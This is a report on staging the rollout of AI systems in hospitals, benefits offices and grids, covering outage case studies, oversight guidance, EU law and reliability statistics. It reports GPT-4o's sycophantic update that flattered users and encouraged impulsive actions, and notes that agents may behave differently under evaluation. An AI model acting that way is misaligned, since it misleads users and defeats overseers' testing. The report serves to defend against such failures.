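In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

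OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, including basing its reward partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update had passed safety tests and tests on fixed sets of questions, and OpenAI had tried it on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the measurements and users' reactions were good.

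The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI hosts the model, no technician had to visit anyone's computer, but the restoration could not undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

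Automated systems can easily detect a crash, as Cloudflare's test did within minutes. The sycophantic GPT-4o, however, answered fluently, on time and without error messages, and users who felt flattered had little reason to complain. Satisfaction ratings were misleading because the defect could raise them. Someone had to read the model's answers and judge whether they were good for the person who had asked.

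Cloudflare's outage included a small example of the same problem. Some customers were still on an older version of its software, which did not crash when it read the faulty file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those with rules to block bots then turned away many real visitors, even though the software appeared to be working.

OpenAI had tried the update on a few users before releasing it to everyone. This trial failed as a safeguard because the measures OpenAI relied on missed the defect, and the company gave too little weight to the testers who had doubts. A longer trial with the same measures might only have made the company more confident. Afterwards OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when its measurements were favourable. It also planned to test for sycophancy, to let some users opt in to earlier trials, and to announce even subtle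 updates.

A hospital could make the same mistake with an assistant that agreed too readily with a doctor's first diagnosis. Doctors might rate it highly and finish their notes faster, and the IT department would see nothing wrong. The GPT-4o case shows that a large AI developer can miss such a change in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but not how often this would happen in professional use.

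### Updates that leave no report

All four cases are on record because something went wrong. Companies rarely write about simultaneous updates that caused no trouble, so nobody can estimate from published accounts how dangerous such updates are in general. Cloudflare's bot file gives some idea of how many harmless updates go unreported. The company sends out a new copy every five minutes, or more than 100,000 a year, and it called the November outage its worst since 2019. The chance that any one copy would cause an outage on that scale must have been tiny.

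The record is also biased in the other direction, because the public usually hears nothing when a defect crashes a few employees' computers and the company withdraws the update. Staging may have prevented many outages that would have become famous. The outages that do occur therefore tend to come from changes that skipped the stages or defects that the stages could not reveal.

Whether to stage an update depends partly on how likely it is to fail. Let p be the probability that an update contains a serious defect, L the harm if that defect reaches everyone, f the share of that harm that staging would prevent, and D the harm caused by delaying the update. Leaving aside the cost of running the stages, staging is worthwhile if

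p × f × L > D

The outage reports are most informative about L, which they show can be very large. They also suggest how f varies. For CrowdStrike's pattern file, which crashed computers at once, f would have been close to 1. For Google's staged release of the new check, it was zero, because the trigger came after the release. For the GPT-4o update, it would have depended on whether anyone was looking for sycophancy. The reports include almost nothing about p, and little about D, the harm that attackers or untreated illnesses would have done during a delay.

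Staging can be worthwhile even when p is very small, because L may be enormous. Suppose one update in 100,000 would disable every hospital in a country for a day, and staging would prevent nearly all of that harm. Staging would then be worthwhile if its drawbacks per update were less serious than a 100,000th of that day's outage, or just under one second of it. Delaying a routine change to the layout of a discharge letter would probably do less harm than that, but delaying a correction to a wrong drug dose could do far more.

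These accounts also come from companies that want to keep their customers. CrowdStrike and Google were unusually candid about technical causes, and described their missing safeguards in enough detail for other engineers to check the explanation. They had less reason to discuss whether managers had rejected those safeguards earlier, or how often similar updates had nearly failed. To estimate p for an AI assistant, a government would need the supplier's log of every update, including the uneventful ones and those that a gate had stopped.

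## Practices proposed to limit correlated failure

Staging does little about defects discovered after every site has the system. Operators therefore also need ways to keep enough sites working when this happens, such as using several suppliers or rehearsing how to work without AI. Most of these practices come from ordinary software engineering, and there is little direct evidence of how well they work for general-purpose AI.

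### What an operator can stage

Besides adding sites, tasks or authority in steps, an operator can roll out the new system region by region, or start by sending it only part of each site's work. The operator can also leave the tasks where mistakes do the most harm until last.

Which sites go first matters as well as how many. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide written with the FBI and the Australian Signals Directorate, advises software makers to plan for differences in operating systems, hardware, settings, network quality and geography, as well as the number of devices. By the same reasoning, five university hospitals with keen staff and new computers may reveal less about an AI assistant than five ordinary hospitals of different sizes.

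Introducing AI one region at a time makes training and support easier, but spreading the first sites among hospitals that still work without it keeps backup nearby if the AI fails.

Staging by authority, which limits what an AI system may decide alone, depends on how carefully people check its work, while staging by number of sites does not. Suppose a hundred benefits offices each handle 200 claims a day, and an AI system gets 1% of them wrong. If five offices let the system decide alone, it makes ten wrong decisions a day. If all hundred offices use it only to draft decisions, it produces 200 wrong drafts a day, and ten get through if caseworkers catch 95% of them. But if caseworkers get used to the drafts and catch only 80% of the errors, forty wrong decisions get through every day, all over the country.

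Adding sites produces different evidence from adding authority, because a system does the same job at a new site but a different job when it has more authority. From a year of drafts, an operator can learn how often caseworkers had to correct them, but not how errors would build up over several steps if nobody corrected them. Each increase in authority therefore needs to start small on its own, even if every site already has the system.

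The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives examples that could serve as steps in a staged rollout. An agent might gather public sources for a policy paper, check whether applications are complete, or recommend decisions and pass borderline files to an official. The guide presents these as possible uses, not as a sequence, but they run roughly from less authority to more.

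In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries recommend staging by authority, with organisations gradually increasing an agent's access and independence and withdrawing some of it after failures. They also advise organisations to sort an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

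The agencies also describe how an agent's power can grow without a formal decision. In their hypothetical example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. A rollout plan that counted only sites would not record this growth in the agent's power.

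Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the harm that one error can do. This makes cascades less likely, because an assistant that cannot write to another organisation's systems cannot spread a mistake there directly, although people can still pass it on. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating high-risk agents from one another, which also makes it harder for them to coordinate. These limits make an agent less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from its connections and permissions.

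### From shadow mode to wider rings

In shadow mode, reviewers can compare a system's output with what staff did. A grid company might compare an assistant's proposed switching plans with those its engineers carried out, and investigate the differences. Sometimes the engineers will have been wrong, so agreement with staff is not a sufficient measure of quality. Reviewing takes time from experts who still have their normal work to do.

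Shadow mode can reveal a common-cause defect before it harms anyone, but not how tired or hurried staff will respond to advice or what will happen when many sites follow it. If a hundred hospital assistants in shadow mode all recommended extra drug orders, the recommendations would look harmless because nobody would place the orders.

This kind of test also suits single answers better than long series of actions. If an agent proposes disconnecting a line and the engineers leave it connected, the agent's next steps no longer fit the real situation. An operator can simulate the effects of each action, but the test is then only as reliable as the simulation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

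After shadow mode, an operator can let a small group use the system and then widen the group in steps, which engineers often call rings. CISA published its guide to this process three months after the CrowdStrike outage, with contributions from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google. The guide covers configuration changes as well as code changes, which matters because the faulty CrowdStrike and Cloudflare files had bypassed the companies' staged software releases.

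CISA divides the process into phases. During planning, the supplier defines success, chooses measures of system health, and holds a "pre-mortem", a meeting to work out how the release might fail. Developers then test the software in conditions close to those of customers. CISA also suggests that they try to make the release process itself fail.

The supplier's own staff use the new version first, and CISA wants managers to encourage them to report even problems that seem negligible. Next comes a canary release, in which a few customers receive the new version or the supplier sends it a small share of requests. If that goes well, the supplier gradually extends the release, but can halt it immediately if problems arise. The supplier then uses what it learned to plan the next release, and CISA advises suppliers to study near misses as seriously as real incidents.

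The internal phase is harder to apply to AI in public services. A software company's employees can tell whether a program crashes, but most do not treat patients or assess disability claims. Hospitals and benefits offices would need their own experienced staff to do this part of the testing.

How much the rings help depends on how quickly someone notices a defect. Suppose an update reaches one site immediately, ten in total after one week, forty after two weeks and all hundred after three. A defect that staff notice after ten days has reached ten sites, and one they notice after sixteen days has reached forty. The intervals therefore need to suit the errors the operator is looking for. A week may be long enough to catch crashes, but it is much too short to catch wrong tax demands that people dispute the following year.

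The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, part of the government's technical standard for AI, covers the change from an old version of a system to a new one. Agencies should plan both rollout and rollback to protect their data. They should check that the new version is ready and stable before sending it any requests. They should then shift work to it gradually, using load balancers, which distribute requests among computers, so that a sudden surge does not overwhelm it. These checks are good at finding a system that has stopped working, but the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably have passed them.

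AI laboratories also staged access to their strongest models in 2026. OpenAI, for example, first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days. It restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That restriction makes misuse less likely, but a few days leave little time to discover errors that emerge slowly in a hospital or tax office.

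### Gates and the people who can stop a rollout

A gate between rollout stages is useful only if its conditions could stop the next stage. Suppose a hospital group tries an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters at five hospitals. Before the trial starts, the group could decide that pharmacists will check 2,000 randomly chosen letters for dangerous medication errors. If they find two or fewer, the group will extend the trial to twenty more hospitals. If they find three to five, the group will wait and check more letters. If they find six or more, or if an error seriously harms a patient, doctors at the five hospitals will go back to writing the letters without AI. The group should base these numbers on the error rate in letters that doctors write without AI.

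Such limits are easier to set before the results are in. Afterwards, managers who have announced a launch date may be tempted to explain away a bad result. Written conditions can also give weight to evidence that is hard to quantify, such as the doubts of OpenAI's expert testers about the sycophantic model. A hospital group could decide in advance that an unresolved objection from any senior pharmacist will block the next stage of the rollout.

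Someone also needs the authority to stop a rollout already under way. CISA advises suppliers to write down acceptable error rates, the steps staff should take when errors exceed them, and whom to call. Senior managers should approve these instructions at least once a year, and teams should rehearse them. For a public service, the plan should name one person who can stop the rollout without asking permission, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The manager responsible for meeting the launch date is a poor choice for either role.

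Some faults spread too fast for a person to respond in time. The Digital Transformation Agency therefore recommends that systems return automatically to the last stable version after critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and that a person analyse any other failure and decide what to do.

Microsoft has built a more elaborate automated gate for updates to its Azure cloud, which includes more than 200 data centres. The program, called Gandalf, monitors crashes, restarts, failed requests, and processor and memory use. It compares these with normal levels learned from past data, because fixed limits proved impractical for so many changing services. When something unusual happens, Gandalf checks whether the timing and location match a recent update. It estimates how many machines and customers the fault affects, then decides whether the update may continue.

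Microsoft's Gandalf system runs two analyses every five minutes. The fast one covers the hour before and the hour after an update reaches each machine, and the slower one usually covers 30 days. Their results sometimes conflict, which Microsoft accepts because the slower analysis can find faults that take days to appear.

Gandalf can also detect faults too small to notice at any one location, and the same approach could help with AI in hospitals. Suppose each of a hundred hospitals normally records about ten serious medication errors a month, and an AI update adds one more at each. Eleven errors would not seem unusual at a single hospital, but the combined total would rise from about 1,000 to about 1,100. If the errors are otherwise independent, the total would usually stay within about 60 of its average, so the extra hundred would stand out. This works only if the hospitals count errors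 in the same way and share the results quickly.

Microsoft says many of its services now rely on Gandalf to check releases, but its description includes no figures for missed defects or false alarms. The signals it lists are technical, so a release check for an AI assistant would also need information about the quality of the assistant's answers.

### Updates after everyone has joined

Each later update needs its own staged rollout. If the supplier hosts the model, the operator must be able to stay on the current version while others try the new one. CISA advises suppliers to let customers control when they receive updates. It also suggests separate groups for customers who want new features early and those who prefer a stable version.

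Staying on an old version also carries risk, because attackers can study a published security fix to find the weakness and then attack customers who have not installed it. CISA therefore discourages customers from staying on old versions as a general precaution, and wants suppliers to make updates reliable enough that customers have no need to. An operator could ask for security fixes separately from changes in the model's behaviour, and move the fixes through the rings within hours. Suppliers may not always be able to separate the two, since training a model to resist a new attack may also change how it answers ordinary questions.

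Running two versions also costs money and can confuse staff. Two neighbouring offices might give different advice on the same question, and support staff would have to know which version each one uses.

### Several suppliers and a limit on each one's share

Using more than one supplier reduces the chance that every site fails together. For example, the Pentagon has added other companies' models to GenAI.mil, and Japan plans to be able to switch models. Using several suppliers protects against one supplier's bankruptcy, withdrawal or faulty update, but it protects less well against wrong answers, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

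Dividing hospitals between two AI suppliers makes it less likely that all of them fail together, but more likely that at least half do. Suppose each supplier's system has a 1% chance per year of a defect that disables all its sites, and 30% of these defects would also disable the other system. If one supplier serves a hundred hospitals, the chance that all of them fail together is 1%. If two suppliers serve fifty hospitals each, that chance falls to about 0.3%, but the chance that at least fifty hospitals fail rises from 1% to about 1.7%, because a defect in either system is enough. The average number of failed hospitals stays the same.

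Using two suppliers instead of one is therefore safer if the region can manage with half of its hospitals. If it can lose no more than a fifth of them, a second supplier makes a disaster more likely. To protect the region against the failure of any one system, the operator would have to limit each system to a fifth of the hospitals, which means buying, testing and supporting at least five systems. Few operators could afford that for every task, but they might do it for a few critical ones, or not use AI for those tasks at some sites.

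The cap should apply to the amount of work rather than the number of buildings, since one large emergency hospital may treat more patients than ten small ones. Neighbouring hospitals should also use different systems where possible. If one supplier serves the whole north and another the whole south, a failure of the northern supplier's system leaves patients there with no working hospital nearby.

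An operator can also cap the share of sites that run any one version of a supplier's system. This is cheaper than adding suppliers, but it protects only against defects introduced in that version, because older defects may be present in other versions too.

Two suppliers may also depend on the same cloud company or document store. Operators can map these dependencies, although Thapa and colleagues warn that tools for listing the components of AI systems are still immature. A second supplier kept only for emergencies may have too little capacity when thousands of offices switch over in the same hour, so operators should test the switch with real workloads.

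The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having redundant agents check each other's output. This adds less protection if the agents run on the same model.

### Sites that stay on the old way of working

An operator can leave some sites without the new system, as a holdback group, to tell the system's effects apart from those of other changes. If benefit refusals rise at all offices during a recession, the AI may not be the cause, but if they rise only at offices that use it, the operator has reason to investigate. The comparison is more convincing if the operator chooses the holdback offices at random, because offices that volunteer to wait may differ from the rest.

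Keeping a holdback group, which continues to work without the AI, is one of the few practices that could reveal slow harm after the rollout is complete. A three-month stage might miss a gradual change in how doctors make diagnoses, while a comparison with the holdback group could still reveal it two years later. The comparison becomes unreliable if the group is too small or its staff use public chatbots on their own.

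A holdback group also preserves older systems and people who know how to use them. Five offices cannot do the work of the other ninety-five, but their staff could help colleagues return to the old procedures. However, the people these five offices serve go without any benefits the AI brings. Rotating the group would share that burden more fairly but make long-term effects harder to measure.

### Rollback and fallback

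A rollback restores an earlier version of the system, while a fallback keeps the service going when operators cannot trust any version. They need a fallback as well as a rollback because every earlier version may have the same defect, or the whole platform may be down.

Rolling back can cause damage if the old version cannot read records the new one created. CISA recommends planning the exact steps, protecting data against loss, and checking afterwards that the rollback worked. These steps do not correct a letter a patient has already received or a claim an office has already refused. To correct these, the operator needs a record of which version contributed to which decision.

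The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want AI agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default. They also recommend letting a system keep some functions running when others fail. For example, a hospital assistant could still transcribe a doctor's notes if only its search through medical records is faulty.

A fallback can be too small even if it works perfectly. An office that handles 1,000 claims a day with AI might handle only 400 by hand, so a five-day failure would leave a backlog of 3,000 claims. If the office could then process 1,200 a day while 1,000 new ones arrived, clearing the backlog would take another 15 days. Keeping more staff would shorten the delay but use up some of the savings that justified buying the AI system.

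Sites can also share a fallback without realising it. Ten hospitals may all plan to hire the same temporary nurses or call the same supplier's helpline. Each plan would work if only one hospital needed it. Drills in which several sites switch off the AI together would reveal this, but they disrupt the service more than separate drills, so operators may want to begin with separate ones.

### Which sector changes first

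Hospitals have emergency generators, but a long power cut still makes their work much harder. Giving the grid company and the hospitals new AI powers in the same week would therefore be risky. If the grid change went wrong, hospital staff would have to deal with a power cut while still learning a new system. Letting the grid company finish its change and run normally for a while before the hospitals start theirs would reduce this risk, but the programme would take longer.

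Public administration may be a natural place to start a staged rollout, because most errors there are slower and easier to reverse than in a control room. Slow errors also take longer to notice, so a few months without visible problems at a tax office would be little evidence that the same model was ready for hospitals, and even less that it was ready for a control room.

Separating the launches is not enough if all three sectors later receive the same model update on the same night. The government or the operators would need to agree with the supplier on separate update periods for each sector. They should also check whether the sectors share other dependencies, such as telephone networks and cloud services.

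CISA's guide is mainly for software suppliers, and the Australian Signals Directorate's is for organisations that build, sell or use agents, so neither sets an order in which sectors should adopt AI. Evidence on how AI failures spread between sectors is also thin. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and found 23 on this subject, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. The case for separating the sectors therefore rests mostly on their known physical dependence on each other.

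### What is law and what is advice

All the cyber agency guidance described here is voluntary, and the Australian standard's rollout criteria are worded only as things agencies "should" do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the strictest advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations that followed this advice would not let an agent decide benefit claims or switch power lines, even in a staged rollout.

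The European Union's AI Act is binding but does not require a staged rollout. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, from the Florence School of Regulation, lists the resulting duties, including risk management, data quality control, technical documentation and record keeping. An operator could stage a rollout as part of its risk management, but could also comply in other ways. Grid companies must also follow separate rules for industrial control systems.

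The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

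The amended law also defines safety components more narrowly. AI that only assists users, improves performance or makes a service more efficient does not count as having a safety function. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Commission gives AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. An assistant that summarises maintenance records would probably not qualify. One that recommends switching actions is harder to classify, because systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still count, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.

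The amended Act permits testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions but does not make wider rollout depend on these tests. This provision is the closest the Act comes to establishing a first stage of rollout in law. The European Union has now extended it, with safeguards, to AI in products such as medical devices.

The table lists the main practices, the route to joint failure that each one limits, and what it costs.

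| Practice | Route it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Common causes that show in the output | Experts' time for comparing results |
| Small first group and wider rings | Common causes that appear quickly | Later benefits for most sites |
| Gradual increases in authority | Common causes and cascades, as long as people check well | Staff time, and less automation |
| Isolation of agents | Cascades and direct coordination | Fewer useful connections |
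| Gates with written conditions | Common causes and common reactions that the measurements can detect | Delay, including from false alarms |
| Staggered updates | New common causes after the rollout | Several versions at once, and slower fixes |
| Several suppliers with capped shares | Common causes within one supplier's system | More buying, testing and training |
| Holdback group | Slow common causes, by making them visible | Some people go without the benefits |
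| Practised fallback | All routes, by limiting the harm | Spare staff, older systems and drills |
| Separate dates for dependent sectors | Cascades between sectors | A longer national programme |

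## What a stage without failures can and cannot show

The decision to move from one rollout stage to the next depends mostly on what happened at the early sites. If ten hospitals use an AI assistant for 90 days without a serious failure, the operator can be fairly sure that serious failures don't happen every week.

### The zero-failure bound

Count each day at each hospital as one trial, and let p be the probability that a trial ends in a serious failure. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

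(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Ten hospitals running for 90 days without a serious failure give 900 hospital-days, and the upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 300 per hospital-day. At that limit, 1,000 hospitals would still have about three serious failures a day.

A record without failures only makes failure rates above the limit implausible. The limit is therefore not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or even zero. The table shows how slowly the limit falls.

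| Clean first stage | Hospital-days | 95% limit per hospital-day | What the limit allows across 1,000 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals for 90 days | 900 | 1 in 300 | about 3 failures a day |
| 100 hospitals for 90 days | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 failure every 3 days |
| 100 hospitals for a year | 36,500 | about 1 in 12,000 | 1 failure every 12 days |
| 1,000 hospitals for 90 days | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 failure a month |

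To rule out a national rate above one failure a month, the operator would need three failure-free months at every hospital in the country. A small first stage therefore can't establish in advance that the national rate is low, but it can rule out high rates, which would do the most harm.

The stage may contain fewer than 900 independent trials. If all ten hospitals succeed or fail together on any given day, because they share a model and that day's updates, there are only 90. The upper limit on the chance of a failure at all ten is then 1 in 30 per day.

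### Rare events that reach every site

Some defects stay hidden until an event affects every site, such as an extreme heatwave, an election or a pandemic. Suppose the event comes once in five years on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that it falls within a 90-day stage is

1 − e^(−90/1826) ≈ 5%

This is the same for ten hospitals as for a thousand, since they are all waiting for the same event.

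The zero-failure bound can be badly wrong when one event can disable every hospital, because it assumes that hospitals fail independently. A 90-day stage at 1,000 hospitals with no failures would seem to limit the failure rate to 1 in 30,000 hospital-days. But if an event that disables every hospital for one day happens on average once every five years, the true rate is 1 in 1,826 hospital-days, about 16 times the supposed limit.

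A longer stage helps, but slowly. The operator would need about three and a half years for an even chance of encountering the event, and 15 years for a 95% chance. Some events have known dates or seasons, so an operator can schedule a stage to include an election or a summer. Adding sites helps if the events are local and the sites are in different regions.

Simulation is quicker because a hospital group can feed an assistant the records from an earlier heatwave, or hundreds of invented variations on them, within days. But a simulation covers only events that somebody thought of. Google could easily have tested its new check with a blank field before the 2025 outage if anyone had thought to.

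### Why testing alone can't establish very high reliability

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

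An assistant that drafts letters doesn't need to be as reliable as a system whose failure could disable every hospital at once. To be 95% confident that such a failure would happen less than once a century on average, a government would need 300 years of operation without one.

Testing is more practical when a system receives few inputs in normal use but can process test inputs quickly. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.3 years for the same reliability. A benefits office is closer to this case than a grid control room, because it can run thousands of old claims through an assistant overnight. But someone must also decide whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than producing it.

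These long waits are also why Butler and Finelli doubted that tests could show that programs fail independently. In one of their examples, a 100-year test would probably include no joint failure, even though joint failures were about a thousand times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

Driverless cars raise the same problem. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as the average American driver. At 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to cover that distance (Strigini, 2021). Ten years after the RAND calculation, *CUBICS* (2026) still calls it impractical to demonstrate rare catastrophic failure rates by mileage alone.

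Software assessors therefore often use Bayesian methods, which combine test results with what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, began with an assessor who has no prior information at all. After a failure-free period t₀, this assessor's probability of surviving a further period t is

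t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the assessor would give the system a 50% chance of running as long again without a serious failure. After 900 hospital-days without one, a rollout to 1,000 hospitals would accumulate another 900 in less than 22 hours. An assessor with no other evidence should therefore put the chance of a serious failure on the first day at about 50%.

In practice, assessors have some prior evidence, such as how the supplier develops and tests its systems. But Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing only modestly raises the level of reliability one can demonstrate. They also cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A 90-day stage in ten hospitals would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing any particular fault of this kind. Across 1,000 hospitals,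 the same fault would appear about once every five years, and a large system may have many such faults.

One response is to stop depending on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers had to get the rest of the required safety from separate protection. A hospital could also assume that its assistant will sometimes fail, and plan a fallback.

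### Letting each safe period justify a larger one

An operator can let a system run for another three months without first proving that it will be safe for decades. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, asked how much further operation a record without failures can justify at an accepted level of risk. Each safe period supports a somewhat larger exposure, which then produces more evidence. They call this bootstrapping confidence and developed it with driverless cars in mind.

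The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. Let s be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past operation without a failure. If the next stage involves k times as much operation, a faulty system would survive both with probability s^(k+1). By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the next stage will be free of failures is

(P + (1 − P)s^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)s)

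Nobody knows the value of s, so the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. That value represents a fault rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far but frequent enough to appear in the next stage.

If P is 90% and the operator wants 95% confidence, k is about 3, so the next stage may involve three times as much operation as all earlier stages combined. With 90-day stages, a rollout could proceed as follows if no failure occurs.

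| Stage | Clean hospital-days so far | Hospitals in this stage | Hospital-days in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 900 |
| 2 | 900 | 30 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 120 | 10,800 |
| 4 | 14,400 | 480 | 43,200 |
| 5 | 57,600 | 1,000 | 90,000 |

All 1,000 hospitals would have the system after 360 days. The first stage begins without an operating record, so the operator must accept the risk based on earlier tests.

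The pace depends heavily on P. If the assessor gives the system only an even chance of having no dangerous fault, k falls to 0.2. The 900 hospital-days without failure would then justify only 180 more, or two hospitals for the next 90 days, so the rollout would have to shrink even though nothing failed in the first stage.

Expanding a fleet quickly also shortens the period of operation that its failure-free record can justify. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five industrial vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which at k = 5 would justify ten more years with the same five vehicles. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, that period falls to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

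The method makes the demanding assumptions that the system and its use will stay the same, and that future work will have the same mix of easy and difficult cases as past work. A summer trial is therefore a poor guide to winter. Bishop and colleagues also point out that an operation may be unable to sample all the conditions that matter while it is very small. A single test car, for example, can't visit every region.

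A large language model almost certainly has some faults, so a high P would be hard to justify for one. Bishop and colleagues think a high P may be plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that stops a vehicle before it reaches a fixed obstacle. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent might be a separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. For complex systems, they suggest starting instead from confidence that the failure rate is very low, but this works only while the amount of operation is small enough for that rate to be negligible.

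A single mishap destroys the confidence that bootstrapping has built up. That is reasonable for failures that should be extremely rare, but an assistant that writes thousands of letters will inevitably make some mistakes. For such mistakes, the operator needs to measure an ordinary error rate and let the rollout proceed if their number stays within a stated limit. Bootstrapping is better suited to narrowly defined disasters.

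The starting confidence may be badly mistaken. The first Ariane 5 rocket passed its reviews with a control system that was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments made before operation that were badly wrong.

Limited operation without failures is most informative when the doubt is about a high failure rate. Strigini (2025) imagines an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but thinks it might fail once in a hundred if the safety analysis is wrong. The overall probability of failure per mission is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it due to the 10% doubt. After 300 clean missions, it falls to about one in 18,000, because a system that failed once in a hundred would probably have failed by then. If the doubt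 had been about a rate of one in 10,000, the same 300 missions would hardly have changed the overall probability.

### Why the next sites may do worse

Hospitals that volunteer for a first stage may be better staffed than the rest. Suppose an assistant suggests a dangerous dose once in 20 hospital-days. If pharmacists at the volunteer hospitals catch 99% of these suggestions, one reaches a patient every 2,000 hospital-days, and a stage of 900 hospital-days has a 64% chance of recording no failures. If busier pharmacists elsewhere catch 90%, a rollout to 1,000 such hospitals would harm about five patients a day, more than the maximum of three that the zero-failure bound seemed to imply.

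The operator could have noticed the problem by counting the suggestions that pharmacists caught, of which there would have been about 45 during the stage. Near misses accumulate much faster than injuries, and an operator can use them to estimate what would happen with less careful checking.

Choosing the first sites at random also helps, just as medical researchers randomize the order in which sites join a stepped-wedge trial. With only ten sites, the operator may want to draw separately from large and small hospitals, since a single draw could easily miss one group. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate how reliable software would be in one environment from tests in another. This is unlikely to have become easier for an assistant whose safety depends on local staff.

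Delayed harm reduces the number of trials that count. If an error takes 60 days to appear, a 90-day stage can reveal only errors from its first 30 days. Ten hospitals would then provide 300 usable hospital-days instead of 900, and the limit would rise to 1 in 100. If the error takes longer than 90 days to appear, the stage provides no limit. An operator can allow for this by keeping the number of sites fixed after the stage ends and waiting for the outcomes.

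The failure rate at each site may also rise as more sites join, as when the extra drug orders together empty a warehouse. Growth can also reduce risk. Bishop and colleagues suggest that traffic may become safer for driverless cars as more of them use the roads. Neither effect is visible at ten sites, so the operator has to check for both again at each stage.

If an AI system behaves better in a trial than in ordinary use, a clean stage is also weaker evidence about what follows.

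### When the model changes before the rollout ends

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that leading models had held first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times during a two-year rollout, and probably at least once during a 90-day first stage. An operator doesn't have to switch models each time, and an older model doesn't become unsafe when a better one appears. But after two years, the supplier may no longer offer the version that the first hospitals tested, or staff may have good reason to want a newer one.

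Under the strictest rule, a change of model resets the evidence to zero. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. If an operator applied this rule, changed models every seven weeks and tried each one at ten hospitals, no version would accumulate more than 490 failure-free hospital-days. The zero-failure bound would therefore stay at about six failures a day across 1,000 hospitals, however long the programme lasted.

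Salako and colleagues consider this rule too harsh, because small changes seldom make a system drastically worse. They let the assessor count experience with an old version, together with a stated and justified probability that the new one is no worse. Adding an independent safety check to an otherwise unchanged system gives strong grounds for such a probability, because the check can usually only prevent unsafe actions. Removing known faults gives weaker grounds, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Replacing a language model gives the weakest grounds of the three, because the new model may answer any question differently.

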